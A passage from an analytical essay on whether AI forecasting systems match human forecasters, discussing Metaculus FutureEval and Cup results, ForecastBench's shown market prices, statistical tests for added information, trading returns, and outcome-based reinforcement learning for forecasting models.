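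The comparison can also be unfair to the AI systems. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October update pointed out that the update compared one model's forecast with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters. This matters less for xAI's and Cassi's systems, which combine several forecasts themselves.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, in which people and current AI systems would answer the same questions. It does not appear to have published the results yet. Until it does, ForecastBench's claim of parity depends on the difficulty adjustment.

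### Professionals and bots on the same questions

Metaculus runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval, in which AI systems, or bots, compete for prize money. It avoids the frozen baseline by paying a team of ten professionals to answer some of the same questions in each tournament, and it hides their forecasts so that the bots can't copy them.

The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before March 15. The professionals answered 99 of these. Wilson (2026) published the analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, for Metaculus in September. For the bot team, Metaculus chose the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals had not answered, so luck on the 99 shared questions could not help a bot get selected. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members'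 forecasts.

FutureEval's head-to-head score is based on logarithms instead of squared errors. For a yes-or-no question it is

100 × ln(*b* / *h*),

where *b* is the probability that the bot team gave to what actually happened and *h* is the probability that the humans gave to it. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. If the professionals gave 80% to the actual outcome, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it about 65%, and a score of −1.25 means that they gave it 79%.

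The bots were far behind until mid-2025, as Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, show.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 (worked out from the p-value) |

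The bots showed no sign of catching up in the first four seasons. Metaculus calculated that chance alone would produce a lead as large as the professionals had in Q2 2025 about once in 100,000 times. By spring 2026, the gap had almost vanished. The intervals for those two seasons do not overlap, so the change is unlikely to be luck.

In the summer results, published on December 1, 2026, the professionals were ahead by 0.26 points a question, with a p-value of 0.935, so their lead could easily be chance. The spring p-value of 0.247 isn't comparable, because the spring test counted only differences in the professionals' favour. Counting differences in both directions would give a p-value of about 0.49.

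The summer estimate is less precise than the spring one, so its smaller gap and higher p-value are not firmer evidence of a tie. A p-value of 0.935 for a gap of 0.26 implies a standard error of about 3.2, compared with 1.8 in spring, which leaves room for a larger lead on either side. Weighting the two seasons by their precision gives the professionals a lead of about 1.0 point, with an interval from 4.1 points ahead to 2.1 behind.

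In spring, the professionals beat the bots on 64% of the shared questions, but their overall lead was narrow. Metaculus found that when the bots won, it was often by a larger margin. This would happen if the professionals were simply more confident. Suppose a certain kind of event happens 90% of the time, and bots forecast 90% while professionals forecast 95%. The professionals would win by 5 points whenever the event happened and lose by 69 whenever it didn't, so they would win nine questions in ten but score worse on average.

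Professionals also did better against bots in the individual rankings than in the team scores. In spring, nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot. By summer, according to Wilson, only four did, although professionals still took six of the top ten places. The rankings use total points across all questions, so a bot that misses some falls behind. In spring, a Preseen bot averaged 23.2 points on the 71 questions it answered, which would have put it fifth if Metaculus had ranked by average.

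Combining the forecasts of a few strong bots improved their score. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while the median forecasts of groups of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger groups did worse because they included weaker bots, and in summer the median of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Strong bots seem to make different mistakes, which taking the median can remove.

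Better access to information seems to help too. The maker of GreeneiBot2, which won the spring tournament, says the bot uses a news service, several AI search tools and screenshots of the web pages that will settle each question. In *FutureEval*, Metaculus' summary of several seasons, prize-winning bots used about 1.7 research sources on average and the rest used 1.0. Prize-winners may also have been more skilled or put in more effort in other ways, so the extra sources may not be why they won.

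Hiding the professionals' forecasts stops bots from copying those ten people, but bots can still read market prices on similar events and experts' predictions in the news. With good sources, a model that only simulates human beliefs might do very well. Even without access to such sources, bots could tie with the professionals by imitating them, and the bot team has not won in any of the six seasons.

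Progress has nevertheless been faster than Metaculus expected. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems would overtake its professionals around mid-2027. The tournament then under way ended with no significant difference between the professionals and the bots, though the bots competed as a team of the best specialised systems, not as a single ordinary model.

### Why a bot can win the Metaculus Cup

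On September 5, 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In FutureEval that summer, the four best individuals were all human.

The Cup is an open competition that Metaculus runs every season, with new questions each week and $5,000 in prizes. Hundreds of people enter, from beginners to experts. A season has only about fifty questions, and according to Astral Codex Ten, every contest of this kind depends heavily on luck.

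Preseen's system came third in the spring Cup, behind two humans, and missed the top five in the summer Cup. On August 20, about two weeks before the summer Cup ended, a bot was first, humans were second and third, and bots were fourth and fifth. By the end, a bot had replaced a human in second place.

Even without luck, first place is a poor measure of which side is better, because it depends on how many strong entrants each side has. If five bots and ten humans were all equally good, a bot would win one Cup in three. FutureEval's team comparison avoids this problem because it gives each side one combined forecast per question.

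The scoring also differs, because FutureEval mainly scores the forecast that stands at one moment, while Cup entrants can keep updating while a question is open, and each forecast counts for as long as it stands. This suits software, which can monitor the news continuously. De Neufville writes that Preseen's system monitored Vatican newsletters for a question about the Pope's travel plans. A person with a job would probably see the same news later and lose points for the delay, even if they reasoned just as well.

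The human entrants also differ, since FutureEval pays ten professionals whom Metaculus picked for their records, while people in the Cup take part for fun or a share of a small prize. The best Cup entrants may be just as good as the professionals, but they have less reason to spend hours on every question. So a bot could win the Cup while the professionals kept a narrow lead in FutureEval, even if all the forecasters were about equally skilled. De Neufville compares tournament results like the Cup's to exhibition matches, and says they don't prove that bots are as good as human forecasters.

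Models without special engineering are further behind. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, each built from a general-purpose model and a news service. In the spring 2026 Cup, one based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd among 1,130 humans, according to Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026*. That places it in the top 3%, but most entrants answer only a few questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions, the bot also ranked 33rd, below the middle.

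### Questions that outlast the test

Nearly all of this evidence concerns events a few weeks or months away. FutureEval's spring questions all resolved between January and May 2026. ForecastBench includes questions about dates up to ten years ahead, but it adds a system to the main leaderboard 50 days after that system's first forecasts. A system that entered in May 2026 could therefore appear in the July rankings based on only about two months of outcomes.

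Accuracy over two months may not carry over to longer periods. People's forecasts get worse as the horizon grows, and some people's get worse much faster than others'. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Nobody has made a similar comparison for current AI systems over several years, because the systems are too new. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that neither researchers nor gamblers want to wait fifty years for a result.

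Short-term success has already failed to carry over on one subject, AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would that year solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. One miss at 5% proves little, and because advances in AI tend to come together, several misses may amount to one large mistake. But people and AI systems erred in the same direction, as one would expect if the systems had largely adopted human expectations about AI progress.

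A tester can check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other even when nobody can score the questions yet. Lukas Fluri and colleagues proposed such consistency checks in 2023 for tasks where people can't verify the answers, and Daniel Paleka and colleagues developed them further for forecasting in 2024. The checks use rules that probabilities must obey whatever happens, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

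One ForecastBench question is about whether a human will land on Mars by 2030. If a model gives this a 12% chance but gives a landing by 2035 only 9%, at least one forecast must be wrong, because anyone who lands by 2030 has also landed by 2035. A tester can detect this error before either date. Replacing both forecasts with 10.5% would lower the sum of the two Brier scores whether people reached Mars by 2030, between 2030 and 2035, or not by 2035.

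However, removing the contradiction adds no knowledge about Mars, and the guaranteed improvement is tiny. If nobody lands by 2035, the sum falls from 0.02250 to 0.02205.

Coherence doesn't establish truth. Suppose one model gives an event a 12% chance by 2030 and a 30% chance by 2035, while another gives it 80% and 90%. Both pass the check that the probability must not fall when the deadline is later, yet they can't both be close to the right probabilities. A model that assigns 50% to every question passes the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to 100%, though its answers contain no information about the events. A model that simulates human beliefs would also pass if the people it simulated were careful with probabilities, however wrong they were about space travel.

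A model can also do well on ordinary questions but poorly on those that require it to connect one event with another. Around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock-market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. Astral Codex Ten reports that the systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The Institute's researchers also said that when they asked a system to assume rapid AI progress, it just raised its forecasts on every AI question without really working out what the assumption implied.

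## Agreement with the crowd, and tests of added information

In live tests, the best AI systems now score about as well as expert humans, and many of their individual forecasts are close to the human ones. The forecasts could be close because the systems and the experts are both near the truth, or because the systems repeat what people think.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems how likely it was that the rate of colds and similar infections would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system said 7% and Preseen's said 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question. Nobody can score these answers for years, so their agreement is the only evidence so far that they are any good. At least three explanations would fit it:

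- The systems found a human forecast and copied it.
- The systems and the superforecaster read the same material. FutureSearch's system cited 212 sources, and a diligent person would have come across some of them.
- All three reasoned independently and came close to the right probability.

Copying is what a human-belief simulator would do, and independent reasoning is what a truth-tracker would do. Shared reading fits either.

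Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. Suppose a simulator would land within five points of a good crowd's forecast 95% of the time, and a truth-tracker would do so 80% of the time. The truth-tracker's figure is also high because a good crowd is usually close to the right probability. Agreement then multiplies the odds that the model is a simulator rather than a truth-tracker by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which is very weak evidence.

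Researchers sometimes score forecasts by how closely they match the crowd's. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the hedge fund Bridgewater. Ten AI agents search the news and forecast separately, a supervising agent looks into their disagreements, and a formula pushes the combined forecast away from 50%. In August 2025, the team ran the system on 1,750 prediction-market questions that were still open. Because the outcomes were not yet known, they compared the forecasts with market prices. The average squared gap was 0.052 with search and 0.091 without, and the team took the smaller gap as a likely sign of better forecasting.

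That is a reasonable way to choose between two versions of a system, but a system that copied the market price would get a perfect score of 0. Alur and colleagues blocked the largest prediction-market sites so that their system could not look up the prices there, though it could still read the news that the traders had read.

### How many disagreements a tester needs

To tell whether a model tracks the truth or copies the crowd, a tester needs the outcomes of questions on which the model and the crowd disagree. Suppose the crowd forecasts a 70% chance for each event in a series, the model forecasts 90%, and nine in ten of the events happen, as the model forecast.

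An event that happens was 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, times as likely according to the model as according to the crowd. An event that doesn't happen was only 0.1/0.3, or one third, as likely. A tester who starts with even odds between the two forecasters multiplies them by one of these ratios after each question. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the average gain per question is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.226 − 0.110 = 0.116.

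Odds of 20 to 1 in the model's favour correspond to ln 20, or about 3.0. Dividing 3.0 by 0.116 gives about 26 questions. Smaller disagreements require many more questions.

| Crowd's forecast | Model's forecast (correct) | Questions needed for expected odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 26 |
| 70% | 80% | 117 |
| 70% | 75% | 486 |
| 70% | 70.5% | about 50,000 |

Halving the gap between the model's forecast and the crowd's roughly quadruples the number of questions needed to distinguish them. If the forecasts are equal, both ratios are 1, and no number of questions is enough.

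Even the 26 questions are enough only on average. Each event that fails to happen cancels the evidence from more than four that do, and about one time in nine, five or more of the 26 will fail to happen. The evidence will then slightly favour the crowd, even though the model is right.

The questions also have to be independent. 26 questions about the same election provide an amount of evidence closer to that of one question than of 26 independent ones. The model must also disagree with the crowd on all of them. If it differs by 20 points on one question in ten and agrees on the rest, the tester needs about 260 questions. Real question sets contain many questions on which large disagreements are unlikely. Dominus found that half of the market questions on ForecastBench had a price within five points of 0% or 100%.

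### What ForecastBench's shown price is worth

Models in ForecastBench's tournament receive the market price along with each market question. GPT-4.5 had the best score of any model on these questions in October 2025, ahead of several newer models. But Bastani and colleagues reported that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the shown prices. It gave exactly the shown price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. They concluded that GPT-4.5 and several other models were simply copying the price, which works well because markets are accurate.

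In August 2026, Dominus published an analysis of how much forecasters add to the market price, covering the 527 forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions. Dominus averaged the difference between each forecaster's squared error and the market's, then repeatedly resampled the questions to estimate how much of that difference could be luck. With 527 tests, a few forecasters will look good by chance, so Dominus applied a correction that aims to limit false positives to 5% of the results flagged as significant. After the correction, 442 forecasters had done significantly worse than the market, and none had done significantly better.

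ForecastBench scores market questions against the price on the day forecasts are due, which is about ten days newer than the price forecasters were shown. Dominus is therefore not quite right to describe this as a comparison with the shown price. On 3,175 questions where both prices were known, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the shown price 0.0843. Somebody who submitted the shown price unchanged would trail by about 0.008, and some of the 442 may have done little more than that. A forecaster could also have improved on the shown price without beating the newer one. However, many of the tournament's systems can search the web, so they could have looked up the newer price.

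Dominus also calculates the score the shown price would have received. The figures below use the Brier Index, where higher is better, and the last column converts them back to Brier scores.

| Forecast | Brier Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the shown price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| The same models, with the shown price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| The shown price, submitted unchanged | 70.93 | 0.085 |
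| The price on the due date | 72.26 | 0.077 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

Without the price, the baseline models, which have no search or other tools, did barely better than a constant forecast of 50%. They did much better when shown the price, but on balance their changes to it made the forecasts worse than the price alone. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, which include much more elaborate systems, 204 scored no better than the shown price.

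Cassi's system and the superforecasters are the exceptions. Cassi's average squared error was 0.0220 lower than the market's (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403, p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' was 0.0173 lower (0.0016 to 0.0354, p = 0.017). Neither difference is statistically significant after correction for 527 tests. Dominus argues that it is fair to use the uncorrected results because others had singled out both forecasters before the analysis.

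That argument works for the superforecasters, whom ForecastBench chose as its human standard in 2024, before anybody had a score. It is weaker for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi's system in July for its high rank on the same leaderboard, and a system selected that way has probably been lucky as well as good.

The superforecasters' lead isn't independent of the market either, because they saw the price on all 90 of their market questions. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Their score measures what skilled people can add to a price rather than how well they forecast without one. The result is also based on only the 57 questions that have resolved.

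The benchmark's own documents confirm this set-up and Cassi's ranking above the superforecasters on market questions. But Dominus calculated the total of 442 and the index values of 51.5, 68.1 and 70.93 from the published data. The index does not change the rankings, because a lower Brier score always means a higher index, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* explains.

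Dominus warns that a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying. One anonymous system near the top of the leaderboard was within half a point of the market price on 67% of questions. It may have copied the price it was shown, looked up the current one, or reached the same answer independently, which is easy when an event is almost certain. Outside teams don't publish what their systems read, so nobody else can tell which happened.

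### A regression that separates copying from knowledge

Comparing a model's accuracy with the crowd's can mislead about whether the model has information the crowd lacks. A less accurate model may still have some, and a more accurate model may only be correcting the crowd's underconfidence. For example, suppose events to which the crowd gives 70% happen 84% of the time. A model that copies the crowd's forecasts and squares the odds would turn 70% into 84% and score better than the crowd without any information of its own about the events.

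A regression handles both cases. It predicts the outcome from the two forecasts together, after converting each into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If *c* is the crowd forecast, *m* the model's forecast and *P* the best combined probability, then

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)) + *b*₂ ln(*m*/(1 − *m*)).

The tester fits the three coefficients to resolved questions and checks whether *b*₂ is above zero by more than chance would explain. If it is, the model's forecast helps to predict the outcome even when the crowd's forecast is already known. A noisy copy of the crowd gets a *b*₂ of about zero, because its departures from the crowd are unrelated to what happens. If the crowd is too cautious, the fit corrects for this with a *b*₁ above 1, so a model that makes the same correction doesn't get a higher *b*₂ for it.

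For example, suppose the fitted values are *b*₀ = 0, *b*₁ = 0.7 and *b*₂ = 0.3. If the crowd's forecast is 70% and the model's is 90%, their log-odds are 0.85 and 2.20. The combined log-odds are 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 2.20, or about 1.25, which corresponds to a probability of about 78%.

When a model's forecasts nearly copy the crowd's, *b*₂ is hard to estimate. In an ordinary linear regression, a correlation of *r* between two predictors multiplies the number of questions needed for a given precision by 1/(1 − *r*²). At GPT-4.5's correlation of 0.994, that factor is about 84. A test of such a model will therefore almost certainly fail to find added information, even if the model has some.

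A positive *b*₂ can also have uninteresting causes, such as newer information. If a model can read today's news and the tester compares its forecast with a price from ten days ago, the model may add only ten days of news. On ForecastBench, a model would pass the test just by looking up the current price, which is 0.008 more accurate than the price shown.

Another is a crowd whose errors don't follow a simple pattern. Suppose it gives 20% to every possible war and merger on a list, and 10% of the wars and 30% of the mergers happen. If the list has equal numbers of each, the crowd is calibrated overall, and no value of *b*₁ can improve its forecasts. A model that gives 10% to every war and 30% to every merger gets a positive *b*₂, although its forecasts don't separate the wars that happen from those that don't.

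When the crowd is small, a model can pass the test without knowing anything beyond human belief. The price in a market with ten traders is a noisy measure of what informed people believe. A model that simulates those beliefs, with errors of its own, provides a second noisy measure, and averaging the two removes some of the noise. If both are equally noisy, the regression gives them about equal weight. A pooler, which combines what different people know, would pass even against a large crowd. So a positive *b*₂ rules out a model that only copies this crowd's forecast, but not every kind of human-belief simulator.

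### AIA Forecaster and the price in busy markets

Alur and colleagues ran a simplified version of this test. They collected 322 questions about politics, the economy and technology from busy markets that resolved in April and May 2025. Their system forecast each question as of five dates without seeing the market price, giving 1,610 forecasts. They then looked for the weighted average of the system's forecast and the market price that had the lowest Brier score.

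| Forecast | Brier score | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.126 | 0.33 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.47) |
| Market price | 0.111 | 0.67 (0.53 to 0.80) |
| Weighted average | 0.106 | |

The system alone was less accurate than the market, yet it received a third of the weight in an average of the two, and that average was more accurate than either. This is some of the best evidence that a language model can add information to a busy market's price, but it has three weaknesses.

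First, the five forecasts for each market share an outcome, so the sample is closer to 322 independent cases than to 1,610. If the interval was calculated as though all 1,610 were independent, it is too narrow.

Second, the weights have to add up to 1, so the market's forecasts can't be made more extreme on their own. The AIA system extremizes its own forecasts by raising their odds to the power of about 1.73. If the market was too cautious, some of the system's weight may come from correcting that caution.

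Third, this was a backtest with live search, and a leaked outcome is information that the market lacked. Alur and colleagues checked 502 search results by hand and estimated that about 1.65% of results leaked something. When they assumed that their system would have forecast 50% on every ForecastBench question where an automatic check had flagged five or more results, its Brier score worsened only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. But ten agents run many searches. If they ran 50 per question and leaks occurred at random, 56% of questions would have at least one leak, and many of those would have fewer than five flags.

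Alur and colleagues' own experiments show how much leaked information can distort a score. When they replaced the underlying model with gpt-oss-120b, the score on the busy markets was 0.108, apparently better than the market's. But 17% of the model's searches had leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions, so they dismissed the result as illusory.

Alur and colleagues also ran a live test, which leakage could not affect. On 64 markets that closed by August 26, 2025, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111 (lower is better). If the difference on each question had a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error would be 0.0125, which is larger than the system's lead of 0.011. Alur and colleagues say they can't distinguish the two statistically. Without search, the system scored 0.361, far worse than a constant 50% forecast, so its accuracy on these events came mostly from recent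 news.

On the 76 market questions in ForecastBench's July 2024 round, Alur and colleagues tried every combination of search and price.

| What the forecast used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Neither search nor price | 0.116 |
| Price, no search | 0.103 |
| Price alone, with no model | 0.096 |
| Search, no price | 0.085 |
| Search and price | 0.075 |

Without search, the model made the price less accurate, as ForecastBench's baseline models did. With search, it scored better than the price even when it wasn't given the price, and its forecast got 87% of the weight in a weighted average of the two. The interval for that weight runs from 42% to 100%, and this too was a backtest. Still, the contrast suggests that a model needs good sources before it can add information to the price.

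### When a weaker model improves a better forecast

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, worked out exactly when a less accurate forecast can improve a more accurate one. Let *g* be the human forecast, *f* the model's and *y* the outcome. Moving the human forecast a fraction λ of the way towards the model's gives *g* + λ(*f* − *g*). Write *e* = *g* − *y* for the human error and *d* = *f* − *g* for the disagreement. The new Brier score is the average of (*e* + λ*d*)², which equals

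average of *e*² + 2λ × (average of *de*) + λ² × (average of *d*²).

The best λ is −(average of *de*)/(average of *d*²), and the improvement is then (average of *de*)²/(average of *d*²). The improvement depends on whether the model tends to be below the human forecast when that forecast is too high, and above it when it is too low. The model's accuracy doesn't appear in the formula.

Suppose a crowd says 70% on ten events, a model says 45%, and six of the events happen. The crowd scores 0.25 and the model 0.2625. The average of *de* is −0.25 × 0.1 = −0.025, and the average of *d*² is 0.0625, so the best λ is 0.4. The combined forecast is then 60%, which scores 0.24, better than either alone. Someone who noticed that the crowd was ten points too high could have made the same improvement without a model. Tiwari and colleagues therefore recalibrated the human forecasts first, using only questions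 that had already resolved.

Four open-weight models forecast the answers to 4,974 questions, about nine tenths of which came from prediction markets and forecasting crowds. The prompts included the question, the date and the rules for resolving it, but no news or market price. The best model scored 0.0946, 25% worse than the recalibrated outside forecasts, which scored 0.0757 (lower is better). Combining the outside forecasts with those of all four models lowered the score to 0.0732, a 3.35% improvement over the outside forecasts alone (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%).

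Newer information can't explain this gain if the models' stated cutoffs are right, because each model's knowledge ended at least 31 days before the forecast date, while traders could read the latest news. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that they ran backtests and can't rule out leakage from training. A separate test on 1,173 questions from late February 2026 onwards gave a similar gain of 0.0023, but its interval (−0.0004 to 0.0049) included zero.

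The gain depended heavily on which forecasts the models' predictions were added to. On the play-money site Manifold it was 0.0037, and on the forecasting site INFER it was 0.0048. On Polymarket, where traders use real money, it was only 0.0004, and the interval included zero. Across markets and crowds, the models' combined weight was 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the fewest participants and 0.03 in the quarter with the most.

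Tiwari and colleagues suggest that larger crowds may already have most of the information a model could add. The pattern also fits a model that only simulates human belief, because another estimate of what people think helps most when few people have given their views. Either way, these models added almost nothing where the human forecast was strongest. Alur and colleagues found a larger gain in busy markets with a better-equipped system, but that system could search, which exposed it to leaks that these four models avoided.

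Another 520 questions, about statistical series, had no crowd forecast for the models to imitate. The outside forecast came from standard statistical formulas, and adding the models' forecasts improved the score from 0.174 to 0.169. The gain was clearest on US economic data, so the models probably had information that the formulas missed. But many economists forecast the US economy, and the comparison did not include their forecasts.

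Tiwari and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the human forecast visible to the models. The models' Brier score improved from 0.102 to 0.098, and the correlation between their forecasts and the human ones rose from 0.60 to 0.84. But the improvement they could make to the human forecast fell by about half, from 0.0015 to 0.0007. A benchmark that shows models the human forecast and ranks them by accuracy can therefore give a higher rank to the version of a model that improves that forecast less. Tiwari and colleagues consider imitation a plausible reason for the smaller improvement but don't claim to have proved it.

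### Trading as a test with money

In a prediction market, a forecaster earns money only by disagreeing with the price and being right. If a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 70 cents, and the event has a 90% chance, a buyer gains 20 cents on average. A forecaster who copies the price thinks the contract is worth 70 cents, so they expect to break even before fees and lose money after them.

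The sample-size arithmetic also applies, almost unchanged, to betting. Under the Kelly rule, which sets stakes so that a bettor's money grows fastest in the long run, the bettor stakes two thirds of their money on this contract. A win then multiplies the money by 1.29 and a loss multiplies it by one third, the same ratios that updated the tester's odds. After 26 such bets, the bettor would typically have about 20 times as much money as at the start.

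One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in the site's history, according to the Hindustan Times. By the Kelly calculation, this 55,000-fold gain would take about 94 bets with a 20-point advantage, or about 1,800 with a 5-point advantage, which is fewer than nine a day over seven months. A bettor could therefore get this return without uncanny judgement, given a steady supply of slightly mispriced markets.

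Luck is another possible explanation. A gambler who starts with $35 and makes only fair bets until he reaches $1.94 million or goes broke will succeed about once in 55,000 tries. If a million people did this, about 18 would succeed, and people would write only about those 18. But few people gamble this way, and Preseen's system has also done well in forecasting tournaments, so luck is unlikely to be the full explanation.

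Other results are harder to judge. FutureSearch started with $100,000 on Kalshi in June 2026 and was up 6% by September. If it had made 100 independent bets of $1,000 at even odds, its profit would vary by about $10,000 from luck alone, so a gain of $6,000 would be little evidence of skill. Alexander also met a founder who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%, and Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins, but admitted that the stock-market result could be luck. These figures come from founders and the press, not from controlled trials.

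Even a real profit may not come from better judgement. Alexander points out that a person might spend hours finding a mispriced market and working out what to bet, then be able to put in only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI system can do this in hundreds of markets a week. The Preseen developer told Alexander that he could not repeat his gain, because his system had already taken the easy profits and similar systems were now competing for the rest. A system can also profit from newer information, which can mislead the regression too, by reading an announcement a minute before other traders. Such profits show that the price did not yet reflect the news, not that the system knew something no human knew.

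Simulated trading is easier to arrange than real trading, but it is also easier to get wrong. A developer takes a backtest and simulates a purchase at the old market price whenever the model disagreed with that price. If the outcome had leaked to the model, the trade looks like the result of good forecasting. The developer can also simulate purchases of any size without moving the price. The version of AIA Forecaster that ran on gpt-oss-120b would probably have made a large simulated profit, because leaks had put its score ahead of the market's.

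### The market on interest rates

In July 2026, the *Financial Times* published a test of how well an AI system, the market and superforecasters predicted the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the test was a backtest that started with the November 2024 meeting and controlled for the model's training cutoff. The AI system did about as well as the market but no better, and the newspaper concluded that the system could not yet identify where the market was wrong.

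A system that copied the market's forecasts would tie with the market, and this system's explanations suggest that it did copy them. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it said its starting points were Polymarket and a tool that calculates the odds of a rate change from futures prices. Models don't always describe their reasoning accurately, but these explanations are consistent with the tie.

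Markets leave little room for improvement on the Fed's rate decisions. *Kalshi maintains a 'perfect forecast record' in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) reports a study which found that Kalshi had beaten professional forecasters. There may still be some room, because a market can favor the correct outcome every time without giving it a probability of 100%. According to Good Judgment's *Alternative data*, an earlier *Financial Times* analysis found superforecasters 30% more accurate than futures markets on the Fed's decisions in 2024 and 2025.

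Good Judgment argues that an AI system anchored to market trackers can't avoid repeating the market's overreactions. It cites the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures swung towards no further rate rises while its forecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. But a system can start from the market price and still depart from it, as the one in the newspaper's test did before the September 2025 meeting, though in the wrong direction.

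With eight scheduled meetings a year, the test can have covered only about 14 decisions. If the AI system had correctly assigned a probability of 75% each time the market price implied 70%, the expected evidence from 14 decisions would favour it over the market by odds of only about 1.09 to 1.

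## Experiments that train models on outcomes

Training a model only on human text and ratings does little to move its forecasts away from a market price it can read. Suppose the market gives 70% to each of many events, and half of them happen. A labeler who trusts the market will prefer a forecast of 70%. If training instead scores forecasts by their squared error against outcomes, a forecast of 70% has an average error of 0.29 and a forecast of 50% has 0.25, so training favors the forecast that disagrees with the market.

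Outcome training rewards a model for predicting events correctly. If a model trained this way beat the best human forecasts, that would be evidence that language models can learn to track truth beyond human belief, at least about events that somebody can check. It would not show that ordinary training has the same effect. Learning to predict news text gives a model some incentive to anticipate events, but it also rewards anticipating what commentators will say about them.

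### How a model learns from an outcome

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the better ones more likely. One version they tested works like this:

1. The researchers take a resolved question from Polymarket and pick a random as-of date from the period when it was open.
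2. A search tool collects news headlines from before that date.
3. The model reads the question and the headlines and writes four answers, each with some reasoning and a probability at the end. The answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
4. Each answer earns a reward equal to minus its Brier score, so the most accurate forecast earns the most.
5. A program subtracts the average reward of the four answers from each answer's reward.
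6. Training makes the answers that did better than average more likely and the others less likely, including the reasoning in them.

Suppose the four forecasts are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and events like this one happen 70% of the time.

| Forecast | Relative reward if the event happens | Relative reward if it does not | Average over many such events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.34 | +0.26 | −0.16 |
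| 40% | −0.06 | +0.14 | 0.00 |
| 60% | +0.14 | −0.06 | +0.08 |
| 80% | +0.26 | −0.34 | +0.08 |

On any single question, an extreme forecast earns the largest reward if it favors the outcome that occurs. Over many questions, forecasts nearest to 70% earn the highest average reward, although nobody gives the model that figure.

The standard version of this method, called GRPO, also divides the relative rewards by their standard deviation, which causes overconfidence. With only two forecasts, the division turns any two different rewards into +1 and −1. Suppose the forecasts are 70% and 90% and the event has a 70% chance. The 90% forecast gets +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't, so its average reward is +0.4 and training favors it, even though 70% is correct. In Turtel and colleagues' test, 39% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90% with the division, compared with 8% without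 it. But without the division, the model sometimes switched to Chinese in mid-sentence or wrote gibberish, so the researchers added penalties for nonsense and for missing explanations.

Human judgement still enters in several places. Polymarket's users decide which questions to ask and how to word them. Journalists write the headlines, which may include odds and expert predictions, so outcome training could make a model better at pooling human opinion by teaching it which people to believe. People or programs also have to resolve the questions, and the reward depends on their verdict, not on the event itself. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for one automated method of resolving questions. But whoever resolves a question can't reward the model for agreeing with them if they don't see its forecast.

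### What the training improved

Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) used a simpler method in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*. They had a model write two forecasts for each question, then trained it to prefer the one closer to the outcome. The table compares this experiment with two later ones by overlapping teams. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Experiment | Model | Training questions | Test questions | Before | After |
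|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, *LLMs Can Teach Themselves* | Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | 9,427 | 2,300 from Polymarket, December 2024 to January 2025 | 0.221 | 0.200 |
| The same | DeepSeek-R1, 14 billion | 9,427 | The same | 0.212 | 0.197 |
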